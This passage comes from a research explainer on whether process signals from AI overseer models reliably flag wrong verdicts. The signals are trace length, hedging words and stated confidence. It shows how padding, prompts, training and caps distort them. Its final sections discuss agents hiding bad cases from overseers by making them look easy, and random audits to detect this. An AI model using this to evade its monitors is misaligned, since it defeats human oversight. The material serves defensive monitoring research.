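Researchers can also alter a trace to test whether a process signal depends on anything besides the chance of error. Braun and colleagues gave Gemma 4 a set of 24 short factual questions, such as what colour snow is. They repeated each question with the reasoning replaced by a counting sequence (1, 2, 3 and so on) of up to 20,000 tokens. They checked that the model would still give the same answer at every length, so the answer's chance of being right was unchanged.

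Padding the trace with counting lengthened it from nothing to 20,000 tokens without changing accuracy. Measures that sum the model's uncertainty over all tokens rose with the padding, while measures that average it fell, because each number in a count is easy to predict. The probability of the first answer token barely changed. Padding could therefore make the same answer look more or less doubtful, depending on the measure.

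The experiment shows that length indicates error only when something else, such as a difficult case, causes the model to write more. It doesn't show how often length misleads in practice, because models don't normally reason by counting.

Words of doubt are also easy to change, but changing them may affect accuracy too. In *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning*, Ozaki, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) looked for phrases in reasoning traces that accompanied a high probability for the chosen answer. These included "maybe" and "perhaps", which a hedge count would treat as signs of doubt. They then told seven models either to use or to avoid the five phrases most closely linked to high confidence. The table shows four of the models, with AUROCs for the probability of the chosen answer.

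| Model | AUROC: normal / avoid / use | Accuracy: normal / avoid / use |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.59 / 0.78 / 0.60 | 27% / 50% / 30% |
| Phi-4 mini | 0.51 / 0.71 / 0.51 | 66% / 65% / 25% |
| Phi-4 reasoning | 0.56 / 0.69 / 0.67 | 80% / 73% / 71% |
| GPT-oss | 0.53 / 0.55 / 0.53 | 78% / 80% / 79% |

Avoiding the phrases made confidence more informative for all four models, though only slightly for GPT-oss. It also made both Phi-4 models less accurate, one of them only slightly. Most questions had four options, so guessing would get about 25% right, and some of the instructions may have disrupted the answers altogether. The results don't isolate the effect of the words themselves, but they suggest that an operator who tells an overseer to sound more decisive should recheck its accuracy and confidence.

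Inserting doubt into a model's reasoning can change what it does next, whether or not the doubt is justified. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens*, Theron (2026) had four small open models solve mathematics problems and state their confidence after each step. At the first mistake, their average confidence was between 95% and 99.9%. Theron then replaced the confidence stated at that step and let the model continue. Inserting 10% rather than 95% made the models 3.7 to 22.5 percentage points more likely to recover from the mistake.

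When the same low figure followed a correct step, the share of problems solved fell by up to 22.8 percentage points because the models abandoned sound reasoning. So a model's response to doubt is not evidence that it has found a mistake. If something in a case made an overseer doubt a correct verdict, its revision could look like careful checking and still end in an error.

### Distortion that nobody intends

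Developers have reason to shorten a model's reasoning because every token takes time and money. Yi and colleagues cut trace length by 50 to 80% without losing accuracy. But even when accuracy holds, trace length may no longer predict errors.

The effect depends on which traces training shortens. If it cut every trace to a fifth of its length, the order and the AUROC would stay the same, but a limit of 4,000 tokens would have to drop to 800. If it mainly shortened the longest traces, those behind wrong verdicts could end up about as long as those behind right ones, which would weaken the signal at any limit. Words of doubt can disappear even faster than traces shorten, as they did when Aneesh and colleagues trained a chemistry model on concise traces.

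A sentence in the prompt can have a similar effect. Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026), in *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, found that announcing a token limit made Qwen3-14B's traces 12 to 17% shorter, almost regardless of the limit. On graduate-level science questions, raising the announced limit from 512 to 16,384 tokens increased the median trace only from about 3,740 to 3,925 tokens. Asking the model to be concise and answer early shortened traces more, reducing the median from 1,083 to 679 tokens on a broader set of exam questions. An operator who added such a request without adjusting the escalation limit would send far fewer cases to review.

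The effort setting changes what a given trace length means. Carlon and colleagues compared finished low- and medium-effort traces from the gpt-oss models with high-effort traces stopped at the same length. Answers from the finished traces were 14.5 to 26.3 percentage points more accurate, mostly because the high-effort model was still working. After 1,000 tokens, a model may therefore have settled on a verdict at low effort but still be early in its reasoning at high effort.

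A hard cap on trace length removes information about the slowest cases, which the operator most wants to rank. On the science questions, 18.7% of Qwen3-14B's traces were still running at 8,192 tokens. With the cap set there, all of them would have the same recorded length, so an operator who wanted to review the slowest tenth would have to pick at random from nearly a fifth of the cases. Forcing an answer at the cap doesn't solve the problem, because wrong early answers often had a high probability.

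Disabling a model's thinking mode may only move its reasoning into the visible response. In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested six models on yes-or-no, multiple-choice and open-ended questions. With thinking mode disabled, DeepSeek-V4-Flash still reasoned visibly in 99.9% of its open-ended responses. An operator who counted only tokens in a separate reasoning field would record no effort for these responses. Counting all output tokens would avoid this error.

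Across five models, a stricter instruction to give only the answer raised the share of open-ended questions answered that way from almost zero to about 40%, but lowered accuracy by about 15 points. Lei and colleagues found the least visible reasoning on yes-or-no questions, where accuracy also stayed fairly stable. An overseer that answers "allow" or "block" may therefore follow such an instruction more often, leaving the operator less visible reasoning to measure.

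### Possible protections

Developers could keep process signals, such as trace length, hedging and escalation, out of training rewards. If training penalises an overseer for long traces or hedges, it favours traces that look easy, whether or not the verdict is right. If it rewards an agent for avoiding escalation, it favours cases that look easy to the overseer. Rewarding only correct verdicts and sound work would remove both pressures, but developers would give up a direct way to shorten traces and reduce escalations.

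Nobody appears to have tested this protection on overseers. In the closest evidence, Devic and colleagues removed a feature of training that can favour long wrong answers, and the length signal changed little. A direct test would train two copies of an overseer, one with a length penalty and one without, and compare the AUROC of their trace lengths.

Combining signals is better tested, but only on cases where nobody was trying to distort them. Braun and colleagues checked which signals still worked when they compared only answers of similar length. The AUROC of length itself fell from 0.686 to 0.524, as expected, while the AUROC of agreement between repeated samples fell only from 0.678 to 0.660. Agreement therefore carries information that length doesn't, and an operator could use it to check suspiciously short traces.

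Agreement between samples offers less protection against a misleading case, because every sample reads the same text. Independent evidence, such as the result of running the code, would be harder for the agent to influence. The operator can also withhold the agent's arguments from the reviewer, as Claude Code's auto mode does. Anthropic tested this for the accuracy of verdicts, but not for trace length.

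An agent can't avoid a random audit by changing how hard a case looks. Random audits don't appear to have been tested against this kind of distortion either, but the 10,000-verdict example shows how they could reveal it. In that example, 15% of the escalated verdicts are normally wrong. If that share falls to 5%, agents may be hiding bad cases, or the overseer may have improved.

An audit of 500 accepted verdicts could distinguish between these explanations. If agents are hiding bad cases, 450 of the 9,000 accepted verdicts are wrong, and the audit should find about 25 errors. If the overseer has improved and the slowest tenth still contains 30% of its errors, only about 117 accepted verdicts are wrong, and the audit should find six or seven.

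These figures assume that the auditors recognise every wrong verdict. If they noticed only 14% of them, like the weaker reviewer in the earlier example, they would expect to find three or four errors in one situation and about one in the other. They could not reliably tell distortion from improvement with an audit of that size.
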